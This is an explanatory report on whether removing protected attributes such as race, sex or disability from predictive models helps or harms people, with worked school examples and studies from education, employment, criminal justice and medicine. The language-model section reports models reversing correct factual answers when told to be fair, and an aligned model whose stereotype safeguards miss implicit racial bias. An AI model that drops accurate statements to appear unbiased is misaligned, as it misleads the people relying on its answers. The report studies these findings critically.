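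This is 1.2 in East and −1.2 in West, and it would be 0 for someone whose features gave no information about the group. The best blind predictor of this kind therefore infers the attribute implicitly. Generali Lince and colleagues demonstrated a method that aligned the predictions for the two true groups, while correcting for a guessed attribute left the original gap.

### Language models

A language model receives text, and signs of a person's gender or origin may appear anywhere in it, so they are harder to remove than a column in a bank's spreadsheet. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025), who found that language models infer demographic traits from stereotypical cues in a conversation. The models encode these traits internally, and the traits affect their answers even when the user has not disclosed them.

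Shao and colleagues tried to remove such information from a model's internal representations. The model predicted whether answers were helpful, using questions and answers from four communities on the website Stack Exchange. Their method finds the directions in an answer's representation that vary most closely with the author's "About me" text, and removes them. This often reduced bias at least as much as a similar method that used explicit labels for traits such as gender and country. It leaves less information about the attribute than unawareness does, but some may remain because the method removes only a chosen number of directions.

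Making a model less sensitive to race can also backfire. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They wrote 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes. In explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed, for instance, that "black" is related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

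Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. On implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50 per cent, the share rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model's share was 38.5 per cent. Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model suggested why: after alignment, it represented "black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts mainly as colours. Sun and colleagues think the model's safeguards against stereotypes were therefore not triggered.

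To test this, Sun and colleagues trained the smaller model on 431 examples in which the two words referred to race. Its implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 42.4 per cent, which supports their explanation. The size of the original effect is harder to interpret, because they count any pairing that one could plausibly take as racial, and a model might pair "black" with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. They also studied only one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words.

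In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) examined the opposite risk, that models treat groups alike when they should not. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model makes no distinction between groups. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and in only half of each set does the right answer distinguish between groups. In one question, the model must choose which headpiece a clothing shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The right answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

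In late 2024, Wang and colleagues ran new tests on ten models. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular earlier tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at distinguishing between groups only when a question called for it, but no better at recognising the distinctions they should make. Telling models to avoid bias almost always made them worse at recognising these distinctions. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but reversed their answer when told to be fair. Telling models to pay more attention to differences led them to also distinguish between groups when they should not.

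Four of the eight sets test facts, such as the content of a law, and their answers are hard to dispute. The other four depend on values, including support for affirmative action in occupations where a group is underrepresented. Someone who rejects affirmative action would not count equal treatment in those occupations as an error.

Work from 2026 shows that training and prompting can change these results, but with drawbacks. *DART* (2026) describes a training method that raised accuracy on such questions from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent. The paper also reports that more accurate answers could come with more harmful explanations, so the method includes an added stage to find and repair these.

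Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets of questions about values. They prompted the models to judge first whether group membership was relevant, and only then to answer. Of the five ways of prompting they compared, this one gave the best recognition of differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

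GPT-5.6 Luna's results on affirmative action depended heavily on the prompt. With a plain question, it recognised 76.8 per cent of the cases that called for a distinction. This fell to an average of 24.8 per cent with three follow-up prompts, two of which asked for an unbiased answer, and rose to 89.7 per cent with the two-step prompt. But in the first step, the model classed group membership as relevant in 96.7 per cent of all cases, when it was relevant in only half. Overall accuracy fell from 60.4 per cent with the plain question to 51.9 per cent with the two-step prompt, barely above the 50 per cent that always recommending equal treatment would have scored.

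## Predicting learning difficulties: how ignoring a disability can cost a pupil help

A school usually predicts learning difficulties so that it can offer extra teaching, and a pupil whose risk it underestimates may go without.

Suppose 1,000 pupils have the same test score, and 100 of them have a recorded disability. Later, 50 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900 develop difficulties. A blind model predicts a risk of 14 per cent for everyone, because 140 of the 1,000 pupils develop difficulties. An aware model predicts 50 per cent for the pupils with a recorded disability and 10 per cent for the rest. The blind prediction is therefore 36 percentage points too low for the pupils with a recorded disability and 4 points too high for the others.

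### The decision and its threshold

Whether this error hurts anyone depends on how the school uses the prediction. The school might offer extra teaching to pupils whose predicted risk is above a certain level, or it might keep them out of a demanding course.

| The school's rule | With the blind model | With the aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra teaching at a risk of 30 per cent or more | Nobody gets it | The 100 pupils with a disability get it |
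| No place on the course at 30 per cent or more | Nobody loses a place | The 100 pupils with a disability lose their places |
| Extra teaching at 12 per cent or more | All 1,000 pupils get it | Only the 100 pupils with a disability get it |
| No place on the course at 12 per cent or more | All 1,000 pupils lose their places | Only the 100 pupils with a disability lose their places |

If extra teaching starts at a predicted risk of 30 per cent, ignoring disability leaves 50 pupils without help that they turn out to need, even though the school may have left disability out to protect them from prejudice. If the school instead uses the same threshold to keep pupils out of the course, the aware model is the harmful one, because it leads the school to exclude 100 pupils, half of whom would have coped. With the blind model, the school excludes none.

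If the school lowers the threshold for extra teaching to 12 per cent, everyone gets help under the blind model, because its prediction of 14 per cent is above the threshold. Under the aware model, the school gives no extra teaching to the 900 pupils who have no recorded disability, and 90 of them will have difficulties.

In this example, the aware model always gives a higher prediction for pupils with a disability, so switching to it can get them help or get them excluded, but it can't make them lose help. At thresholds up to 10 per cent or above 50 per cent, both models lead to the same decision for every pupil.

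A school could set its threshold by weighing costs against benefits. If extra teaching costs c per pupil and is worth b to a pupil who would otherwise have difficulties, it is worth offering when the risk is above c/b. A threshold of 12 per cent means that the benefit is about 8.3 times the cost. If teaching one pupil costs 1 unit, teaching all 1,000, as the school would with the blind model, costs 1,000 and produces benefits of 1,167, a net gain of 167. With the aware model, the school teaches only the 100 with a disability, which costs 100 and produces benefits of 417, a net gain of 317, but 90 pupils who needed help no longer get it. Better information can't reduce the expected net gain for a school that sets its threshold correctly, but it can leave particular pupils worse off.

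Many schools have a limited number of support places instead of a fixed threshold. Goodrich, Fitton and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Risk for Reading Difficulty among Spanish-English Speaking Students*, report that schools typically aim extra support at the lowest 20 to 25 per cent of pupils. Suppose the school has 200 places for these 1,000 pupils. With the blind model, it can only draw lots, and would reach about 28 of the 140 pupils who will have difficulties. With the aware model, it would give places to the 100 pupils with a recorded disability and draw lots among the others for the remaining 100, reaching about 60 of the 140. But the chance of a place for a pupil without a recorded disability would fall from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

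Mistakes are also easier to correct when the decision is to give a pupil extra help. Goodrich and colleagues cite researchers who accept more false alarms in screening because teachers soon notice when a child is coping and can return them to ordinary lessons. If a school keeps a pupil out of a course, the pupil has no such chance to prove the prediction wrong.

Support also changes the records used to train the next model. Suppose extra teaching reduces the number of pupils with difficulties from 50 to 25 among the 100 with a disability. An aware model fitted to the new records then predicts a risk of 25 per cent for these pupils, and a school with a threshold of 30 per cent would withdraw the teaching that lowered their risk. The school needs to estimate the risk pupils would face without help, but its records no longer show this once help has begun.

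### Whether a disability adds anything to a test score

The example assumes that pupils with a disability have more difficulties than others with the same score, which group averages can't establish. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Intersections* reports that pupils in special education were more likely than others to score far below the benchmark for early reading more than once in a school year. A model that ignores disability but uses those scores already takes this difference into account. The National Center on Improving Literacy, an American centre that advises schools on reading, also warns that comparing group averages isn't enough to show whether a screening test is biased.

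Stevenson, Reed and Tighe (2016), in *Examining Potential Bias in Screening Measures for Middle School Students*, studied 4,215 American pupils in the sixth to eighth grades. They looked for differences between pupils with the same score on either of two common tests, one of reading aloud and one of comprehension. For pupils with learning disabilities, only the eighth-grade scores showed any evidence of bias. In the sixth and seventh grades, a model that used a pupil's disability status might therefore have made much the same predictions as one that ignored it.

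This suggests that disability doesn't always matter once a school has good test scores. But finding no clear difference doesn't prove that there is none. A reading test also measures the effects of a reading disability fairly directly, while it is a much less direct sign of how a pupil with epilepsy or chronic pain will do at school.

### When the same score means different things

A disability can also change what a score means. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a test with a rigid time limit. A pupil who processes information slowly because of a cognitive disability or test anxiety will seem less capable than they are.

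Suppose a test without adjustments takes 10 points off the scores of pupils with a visual impairment, so those who score 50 have a true level of 60. Suppose also that 30 per cent of pupils with a true level of 50 develop learning difficulties, compared with 15 per cent of those with a true level of 60. If one in ten pupils who score 50 has the impairment, a model that ignores it predicts a 28.5 per cent risk for everyone with that score, nearly twice the real risk for the pupils with the impairment.

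Here an aware model would lower the predicted risk for pupils with a disability to 15 per cent. It uses the disability to correct the score, just as the insurer's model used race to correct for a preference for red cars. If the school keeps pupils with a risk of 20 per cent or more out of a demanding course, ignoring disability now makes pupils with a disability lose their places, although it protected them in the example of the 1,000 pupils.

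The impairment may distort the score and also make school harder. Suppose it makes lessons difficult to follow, which adds 15 percentage points to the risk at any level of ability. Pupils with the impairment who score 50 then have a risk of 30 per cent, the same as everyone else with that score. Adding the impairment to the model wouldn't change any prediction, and a study like Stevenson and colleagues' would find no bias at this score. But the school could still misunderstand these pupils, who are able but can't follow the lessons, and may need accessible materials more than extra practice. *Comparison of Literacy Screener Risk Selection*, which compares English learners with pupils who are proficient in English, makes the related point that similar cut-off scores don't imply that both groups need similar help.

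The most direct remedy is to give the test with adjustments such as extra time, which the law may require anyway. The score then means the same for everyone, and the model no longer needs the attribute to correct the score. Adjustments can also be tailored to each pupil, unlike a statistical correction applied to a whole group.

*AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) gives the example of an employer with 1,000 job applicants, 50 of whom have a disability. Five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, which slows them down on an online test that isn't fully accessible. A model that treats long response times as a sign of low skill may reject all five, even though it has no data on disability.

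Suppose the delay lowers the scores of the five by 10 points each. The 50 applicants with a disability then lose 1 point on average, so a model that also uses disability status would add about 1 point to each of their scores. The scores of the five would still be 9 points too low, and those of the other 45 would be 1 point too high.

Goodrich and colleagues found that what a score means can also depend on how children are taught. They followed 220 children in Texas and South Carolina from kindergarten to first grade. All of the children heard Spanish at home, but 123 had lessons half in Spanish and half in English, while 97 had lessons only in English. The researchers counted a child as having a reading difficulty only if the child read poorly in their better language.

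For each kindergarten test, the researchers chose a cut-off that would catch at least 90 per cent of the children who later had difficulties, and counted the false alarms. In one test, children named English letters as fast as they could. Among children who had no later difficulties, it wrongly flagged 24 per cent in the bilingual classes and 83 per cent in the English-only classes. A school would have had to flag about 84 of the 97 children in the English-only classes to find the 23 who needed help.

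Spanish vocabulary was misleading in the English-only classes. In about 68 per cent of pairs of one child with later difficulties and one without, the child with difficulties had the larger Spanish vocabulary, perhaps because that child had heard less English. In the bilingual classes, Spanish vocabulary did not indicate risk. A simple model fitted to all the children without data on their classes would have to give the Spanish vocabulary test the same weight for everyone.

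All the bilingual classes were in Texas and most of the English-only classes were in South Carolina, so other differences between the states, rather than the type of teaching, could explain the result. The researchers also used a lower reading score as the cutoff for difficulty in the English-only classes.

### What a yes-or-no field leaves out

The case for a model that uses disability status is weaker if the school's data on disability are poor. Trewin argues that disability differs from attributes such as gender and race because it takes many forms, varies in severity and often changes over time.

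In the example of the 1,000 pupils, suppose that 50 of the 100 pupils with a recorded disability have dyslexia and the other 50 have a mobility impairment. Of those with dyslexia, 45 have difficulties. Of those with a mobility impairment, 5 do, which is the same rate as among pupils with no recorded disability. The aware model still predicts 50 per cent for all 100, because its only information is that they have a disability.

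For the pupils with a mobility impairment, the blind prediction of 14 per cent is much closer than the aware one to the true risk of 10 per cent. If the school excludes pupils with a predicted risk of 30 per cent or more from the course, 45 of these pupils would lose places they could have managed under the aware model. Beigang would count this as wrongful discrimination, as he does when a model overestimates the effect of a learning disability. The pupils with dyslexia would miss out on any help that starts at a predicted risk of 60 per cent, even though their true risk is 90 per cent.

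The school could record the type of disability instead, but each group would then be small. If the 100 pupils were split evenly among 20 conditions, each group would have five pupils. Even if the true risk were 50 per cent for every condition, chance alone would produce a rate of 20 per cent or less, or 80 per cent or more, in an average of three in every eight groups. Trewin warns that a data set may hold too few people with a given type and severity of disability for a model to find any pattern.

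The effect of a condition also depends on the surroundings. Trewin follows the United Nations convention on disability, which describes disability as resulting from the interaction between a person's impairment and the barriers they face. A pupil who uses a wheelchair may miss lessons in a building without a lift but attend every lesson in one with a lift. A model fitted to records from the first building would overstate the risk in the second.

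Many pupils have a disability that the school has no record of. Cassidy, Reggio and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of undiagnosed dyslexia in African-American primary school children*, asked teachers at two schools in New Orleans to complete a questionnaire on 246 young pupils, most of them Black and from low-income families. The questionnaire flagged 121 as being at risk of dyslexia. The researchers obtained consent to test 92 of these, and found that 57, nearly a quarter of all the children screened, had a profile consistent with dyslexia.

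Cassidy and colleagues partly blame American law, which excludes reading problems due to "environmental, cultural, or economic disadvantage" from its definition of a learning disability. They think this encourages schools to attribute poor reading to poverty. Their own figure may be too high, because a child could qualify by reading poorly for their age, which poor teaching can also cause. Even so, it suggests that a field for recorded disabilities could miss many of the pupils it is meant to help.

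An aware model can harm undiagnosed pupils. Suppose that 60 of the 900 pupils without a recorded disability have an undiagnosed one, and that 30 of those 60 will have difficulties. Their true risk is 50 per cent, but the aware model predicts 10 per cent, which is lower than the blind model's 14 per cent. If the school gives extra teaching to pupils with a predicted risk of at least 12 per cent, these pupils lose it when the school switches to the aware model. If richer families find it easier to get a diagnosis, the switch also moves help from poorer pupils to richer ones.

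Other people know they have a disability but prefer not to disclose it, often with good reason. Trewin cites an experiment in which job applicants who mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26 per cent fewer positive replies from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect their work. Schools often have information about disability, as Trewin and colleagues point out, but families still decide how much to tell them.

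How the school uses the prediction affects whether a family discloses a disability. In the example, disclosure raises a pupil's predicted risk from 10 to 50 per cent. Under one rule the pupil would then get extra teaching, but under another they would lose a place on the course. A family that doesn't know which rule the school will apply may not disclose the disability, and the model will then treat the pupil as having none. The school could try to guess undisclosed disabilities from other data, but *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) repeats a warning that acting on such guesses is an "ethical minefield".

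### Screening every pupil

A school that doesn't want to rely on records can test pupils' skills more closely. The National Center on Improving Literacy (2026) recommends screening every pupil in a class with a quick, inexpensive test and reserving longer, more costly diagnosis for those whose results show a raised risk or who don't respond to early help.

Goodrich and colleagues cite a common standard that such tests should flag at least 90 per cent of the pupils who will have difficulties and at most 20 per cent of those who won't. A further test that just met this standard would flag 298 of the 1,000 pupils, including 126 of the 140 who will have difficulties. The aware model with a threshold of 30 per cent finds only 50 of the 140. The further test requires no data on disability, and it can find pupils whom nobody has diagnosed. But it might work less well for some groups. If it caught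 only 60 per cent of the pupils with a recorded disability who will have difficulties, it would miss 20 of those 50.

California has adopted this approach. According to PACE (2025), the state requires all public schools to screen children from kindergarten to second grade for reading difficulties by the 2025–26 school year. Multitudes' *Approach to Screening Model Building and Evaluation* describes one screener, from the University of California, San Francisco, that calculates a child's risk of reading difficulty from four assessments that together take less than ten minutes. The formula uses only the scores, so it is a blind predictor, but the developers did use data on children's English proficiency to check whether its predictions were equally accurate for different groups.

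The same check for disability would be harder. Of the roughly 5,500 children who took part in developing Multitudes, 6.1 per cent had had a special education or disability plan at some point and 46.2 per cent had not. The developers didn't know whether the other 47.7 per cent had ever had one.

Most evidence on whether screening works equally well for all children concerns language. *Differences in Reading Screening Accuracy by Percentile Cutoff and English Proficiency* tested prediction models on 1,692 Californian children in kindergarten and first grade. Most of the models could be tuned to flag more than 80 per cent of the children with difficulties (sensitivity) while leaving more than 80 per cent of the others unflagged (specificity). But they were more accurate for children who spoke only English than for those still learning it, especially when predicting difficulties at the end of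 the following school year.

Many studies don't report such comparisons. *A narrative review of school-based screening tools for dyslexia among students* examined 16 studies and found none that gave the ethnicity of the pupils who screened positive. *Combine Virtual Reality and Machine-Learning to Identify the Presence of Dyslexia* (2025) reports no fairness measures because its sample was too small to divide further. *Development and item selection of the language and dyslexia screening questionnaire* does compare groups. Its questionnaire identified 88 per cent of bilingual children with dyslexia and 75 per cent of monolingual ones, but only 32 of the children were bilingual, so the difference may be due to chance.

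In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026) built a model to help specialists diagnose autism and tested it with 639 toddlers who were already receiving support for developmental delays. It identified more than 90 per cent of the autistic children. False positives were rare but more common in advantaged groups. The researchers think this may mean that the model underdiagnoses children from minorities. When a diagnosis leads to services, a false positive may bring a child help, so advantaged children would also benefit more from the model's mistakes.

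Kaat and colleagues left out children with blindness, hearing loss, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and several other conditions, because they thought a specialist doctor should assess these children. Their results therefore don't show how well the model would work for an autistic child who also has one of these conditions.

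## What happened when protected attributes were removed from real predictions

Researchers have tested the effect of leaving out a protected attribute by fitting the same kind of model to real records with and without it, then comparing the predictions. They usually report each model's overall accuracy and how much its results differ between groups. Few count the people who would gain or lose from leaving the attribute out, but readers can often get a good idea of the number from the published figures.

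The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who turned out to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Students who may drop out

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used the records of 93,457 on-campus students and 24,198 fully online students at a large American public university. They counted students as dropouts if they had not returned a year after first enrolling. They trained two models on earlier intakes and tested them on the students who enrolled in autumn 2018. The aware model used 58 features, including four protected attributes: gender, first-generation college status, underrepresented minority status, and high financial need.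 The blind model used the other 54.

Leaving out the attributes made almost no difference to accuracy. For online students, the better of the two types of model tested was right in 75.8 per cent of cases with the attributes and 75.6 per cent without them, a difference of about 14 students out of 6,939. On campus, it was right in 83.9 per cent of cases either way. This seems to be mainly because the attributes had little to do with dropping out at this university. A model that used only the four attributes and their combinations scored 0.006 on a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value. Other features acting as proxies for the attributes explain less, since gender was the only attribute they predicted at all well.

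When Yu and colleagues added the protected attributes, the order of students on the risk list changed slightly. Online students with high financial need moved down by an average of 60 places, and other online students moved up by 105. That difference of 165 places is 2.4 per cent of the list's length. On campus, the largest difference was between first-generation students and the rest, at 89 places out of 14,275.

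Yu and colleagues count this as a small improvement in fairness, because groups that drop out more often received lower risk scores, and they recommend including the attributes. Their reasoning works if a high score is a stigma. But such a model is meant to find students who need support, and a student with a lower score is less likely to get it. Online students with high financial need dropped out more often than other online students (45.8 per cent compared with 40.5), and the blind model gave them a slightly better chance of help.

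Bird, Castleman and Song found a larger effect in the opposite direction in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (working paper 2023, journal article 2025). They built two models from Virginia community college records. One predicts whether a student will finish a course with a C or better, and the other predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate within six years. The basic versions of both models did not use race.

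The blind course model overestimated Black students' chances of success. Among the 30 per cent of students with the lowest predicted chance of success, 53.8 per cent of white students completed the course, compared with 47.2 per cent of Black students. Bird and colleagues imagined colleges that help the tenth of students with the lowest predictions. They replaced the least risky white students in this group with the riskiest Black students outside it, until the Black and white students in the group had the same actual success rate. This raised the number of Black students receiving help by 23.3 per cent and lowered the number of white students by 14 per cent.

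This method may exaggerate the error, because two groups can have different average success rates below the same cut-off even if every prediction is correct. But Black students also did worse than white students within narrow bands of predicted scores, which averaging below a cut-off can't explain.

When Bird and colleagues added race to the course model, the shortfall in help for Black students shrank, especially among the students at greatest risk, and overall accuracy barely changed. A model that ignored race would therefore have left some Black students without help even though they were more likely to need it than some white students who got it.

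For degrees, adding race made the shortfall slightly larger. The weights the two models gave race help explain this. In the course model, being Black lowered a predicted probability of 50 per cent to about 43 per cent. In the degree model, it lowered the same probability by less than one percentage point, which could have been due to chance. The same researchers built both models using similar data from the same colleges, yet the effect of race differed, so a college can't assume that what works for one prediction will work for another.

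Earlier studies had often concluded that such models underestimate Black students' chances of success, because they wrongly flag a larger share of the Black students who go on to succeed. Bird and colleagues found this too. Both findings can be true, because a group with a lower success rate has more of its members below any cut-off, including some who will succeed. The American Educational Research Association's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* points out that false predictions of failure could bring these students more support or keep them from being admitted, depending on how the college uses the predictions.

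The shortfall was more than twice as large for students in their first term, who had no earlier college marks for the model to use. This matters because many institutions want predictions at the start. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines systems that companies sell to colleges, says that a college sorts students into levels of support at enrolment, before it has any marks for them. It also lists first language and source of funding among the possible proxies.

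Some systems have used these attributes directly. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Wisconsin public schools received a list twice a year that marked each pupil's risk of not graduating on time as green, yellow or red. Many teachers and school administrators didn't know that the model used race and eligibility for free or cheaper lunches. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), the founders of a school's first Black Student Union recalled telling a reporter why such labels hurt, and noted that the state had removed the scores from school dashboards that October. Accuracy measures don't capture this kind of harm, which can occur even if the label brings a pupil extra help.

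### A declared disability at a distance-learning university

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested removing disability status from predictions of students' final results. It used 2013–14 data on students taking a social science module at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The data record whether each student had declared a disability.

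Removing this field left the AUC of one type of model unchanged at 0.65 and lowered the AUC of the other three by 0.01. It also brought the predictions for students with and without a declared disability closer together. On a scale where 0 means the two groups' predictions have the same distribution and 2 means they don't overlap, the difference fell from 0.59 to 0.32.

Kim and Kim still call this approach ineffective, partly because a third model reduced the difference further, to 0.28. That model also left out the student's highest level of education, which they believe disability affects. But most of the reduction came from removing the disability field alone.

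Kim and Kim infer that disability has at most a weak causal effect on results, but the evidence for this is limited. Their algorithm estimates causes from correlations and assumes that variables are continuous and have linear effects, but disability and the final result are both yes-or-no variables in their data. The disability field records only the disabilities students chose to declare and doesn't distinguish between kinds. All the students had also already enrolled at a university, so a school that predicts difficulties for all its pupils can't conclude from this study that disability would add nothing to its predictions.

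Kim and Kim also predicted final mathematics marks, out of 20, in two Portuguese secondary schools. With the simplest type of model, the typical error was 2.03 with gender and 2.01 without it. The error rose to 4.17 in the third model, which left out everything that gender might have influenced, including marks from earlier in the year. Kim and Kim take this as a sign that the predictions depend heavily on gender. But earlier marks are usually among the best predictors of a final mark, so the loss of accuracy may have little to do with gender.

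### Four public programmes

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested removing protected attributes in four settings where a prediction decides who or what gets limited help or attention. They measured fairness by comparing groups on recall, the share of those in need whom the programme reaches. When models were chosen only for accuracy, recall was 30 to 100 per cent higher in one group than in the other.

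| Programme | What the model predicts | Attribute removed | Effect on the gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | A return to jail within a year | Race | Somewhat wider |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | A violation within a year | Median income | None |
| Support for pupils in El Salvador | Not returning to school the next year | Age relative to school grade | Somewhat narrower |
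| Help for school crowdfunding projects in the United States | Not reaching the funding goal within four months | Poverty level | Somewhat narrower |

In El Salvador, the programme could support 10,000 of about 300,000 pupils a year. Removing the attribute narrowed the gap, but a moderately smaller share of those places then went to pupils who would have left school.

Discrimination law typically protects only one of the four attributes, race, and removing it widened the gap. Lamba and colleagues closed the gap in all four settings, with almost no loss of accuracy, by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Lipton and colleagues also favour this approach.

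### Ranking applicants for college

The effect can be much larger when a model is free to use the other features differently for each group. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) simulates a college that ranks applicants by the grades they are likely to get. The college can admit more Black students if it tolerates more low grades among its students. If it keeps the share of students with a grade average below 2.75 at 14 per cent, Black students make up 7 per cent of those admitted with the blind model and 19 per cent with the aware one.

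The aware model does this by distinguishing more accurately between applicants. The blind model ranked some applicants among those most likely to get low grades, while the aware model correctly placed them in the lowest-risk tenth. Their high school records seem to have meant something different from similar records in the majority group, as in the example from Dwork and colleagues where talented members of two groups choose different subjects. Since places are limited, each additional Black student takes a place that the blind model would have given to someone else.

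*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of admissions at a selective American college, cites earlier research there which found that removing race from the algorithms that ranked applicants made the top of the ranking less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic quality. Removing race also made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

### Income, employment and job training

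The strongest evidence for removal comes from Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. They predicted income and employment from American census data on up to 3.2 million people, and future employment from data on 69,372 Swiss jobseekers. They removed either sex or race from the American data, and either gender or citizenship from the Swiss data. Accuracy never fell by more than 1 per cent and sometimes rose. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions shrank by 15 to 80 per cent. For race, the reduction was usually around 20 per cent.

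Höltgen and Oliver fitted a simple model to data from New York, using only education and sex to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. To get a favourable prediction, a man needed an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, while a woman needed a master's. When the model had no data on sex, everyone needed a bachelor's degree.

| Model | Men with a favourable prediction | Women with a favourable prediction | Accuracy |
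|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Blind logistic regression | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| Aware decision trees | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

If a landlord chose tenants by these predictions, switching from the first model to the second would exclude the 9 in every 100 men whose highest qualification is an associate's degree. It would give a chance to the 24 in every 100 women who have a bachelor's degree but no master's. Women would then do better than men overall, because more of them have higher degrees.

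Part of the gap in the aware model comes from the way logistic regression works. This standard method for yes-or-no outcomes adds up the weighted features to get a total, z, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the model has data on sex, being a woman changes z by the same amount whatever the person's other features. But a fixed change in z makes more difference to a probability near 50 per cent than to one near 0 or 100. Suppose that among the best-qualified people, 95 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women have a high income, a difference in z of about 0.75. If the model applies that difference to everyone, then where it predicts 50 per cent for a woman, it predicts 68 per cent for a man with the same qualifications. The 5-point gap at the top becomes an 18-point gap in the middle, even if the real gap there is smaller. In practice the model fits this weight to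 all the data, but the weight can still be wrong for people near the threshold.

Decision trees don't have this restriction. The aware version required a bachelor's degree from men instead of an associate's, but still required a master's from women (last row of the table). The restriction in logistic regression therefore accounts for about 9 points of the 26.5-point gap between men and women.

The rest of the gap involves the threshold, which can magnify differences in any kind of model. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in the first has a 52 per cent chance of a high income and everyone in the second has a 48 per cent chance. With a threshold of 50 per cent, an aware model accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so a 4-point difference in income prospects becomes a 100-point difference in decisions. A blind model predicts 50 per cent for everyone and accepts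 them all. The aware model is right in 52 per cent of cases and the blind model in 50 per cent.

Removing the protected attribute reduces accuracy so little here because it changes decisions only about people close to the threshold, for whom either prediction is almost equally likely to be right. The term "model multiplicity" in the paper's title refers to cases like this, where several models are about equally accurate but treat particular people differently. In such cases, an institution can't justify using sex just by pointing to its model's accuracy, because a model that ignores sex might be as accurate.

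Höltgen and Oliver apply this to a dispute in Austria. The public employment service developed an algorithm that sorts jobseekers into those with good, medium and poor prospects of work. The service planned to offer expensive training only to the middle group, assuming they would benefit most. The published version gave women a lower score than men with otherwise identical features, and lowered the score again for women, but not men, with caring duties. As a result, the model put 5 per cent of women in the group with the poorest prospects, compared with 3 per cent of men. Defenders argued that the model reflected people's real chances on the labour market as closely as possible. After legal and political controversy, Austria had still not put the algorithm into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote in 2025.

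The penalty for being a woman would have lowered a predicted chance of 25 per cent to about 22.5 per cent. Even a change this small can move someone across a threshold.

Höltgen and Oliver didn't have the Austrian data, so they reconstructed the system with the Swiss data. Their models predict whether a person will have work for at least 6 of the next 24 months, and anyone whose predicted chance is below 25 per cent gets no training.

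| Model | Men refused training | Women refused training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Decision trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Decision trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With decision trees, removing gender would give 22 more women in every 1,000 access to training and deny it to 6 more men in every 1,000. Decision trees, the more flexible method, produced a larger gap here than logistic regression, so avoiding logistic regression doesn't solve the problem.

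Removing gender helps women in this system because the system denies training to the people with the worst prospects. If the service gave training to those people instead, the model that uses gender would send more women to training, and removing gender would make some of them lose their place. Höltgen and Oliver themselves warn against leaving out protected attributes by default, and mention health as an area where using them may do more good than harm.

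### Reoffending and medical treatment

A prediction of reoffending that ignores sex can harm women. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk from 1 to 10, in Broward County, Florida. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, because women tend to reoffend less than men with similar criminal records. If a judge detained everyone with a score of 7 or more, some women would stay in jail while men who were just as likely to reoffend went home. Adding sex to the model would correct this error but would also raise men's scores.

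*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested removing race from models that predict whether patients will stay on medication for opioid addiction. In all four types of model, the AUC fell by about 0.002 or less. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, changed much more. With logistic regression, it fell from 65.1 to 55.8 per cent for Black patients and rose from 35.5 to 38.8 per cent for white patients. Removing ethnicity also lowered the rate for Hispanic patients, from 55.7 to 47.1 per cent.

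As at the school, whether removing race helps Black patients depends on what happens to those who are flagged. Suppose a flag means that a patient is likely to stop treatment early. If it makes doctors reluctant to prescribe the medication, removing race benefits about 93 in every 1,000 Black patients who would have stayed in treatment. If it leads to extra visits and counselling, removing race may harm Black patients, because the model would probably also miss more of those who are about to stop.

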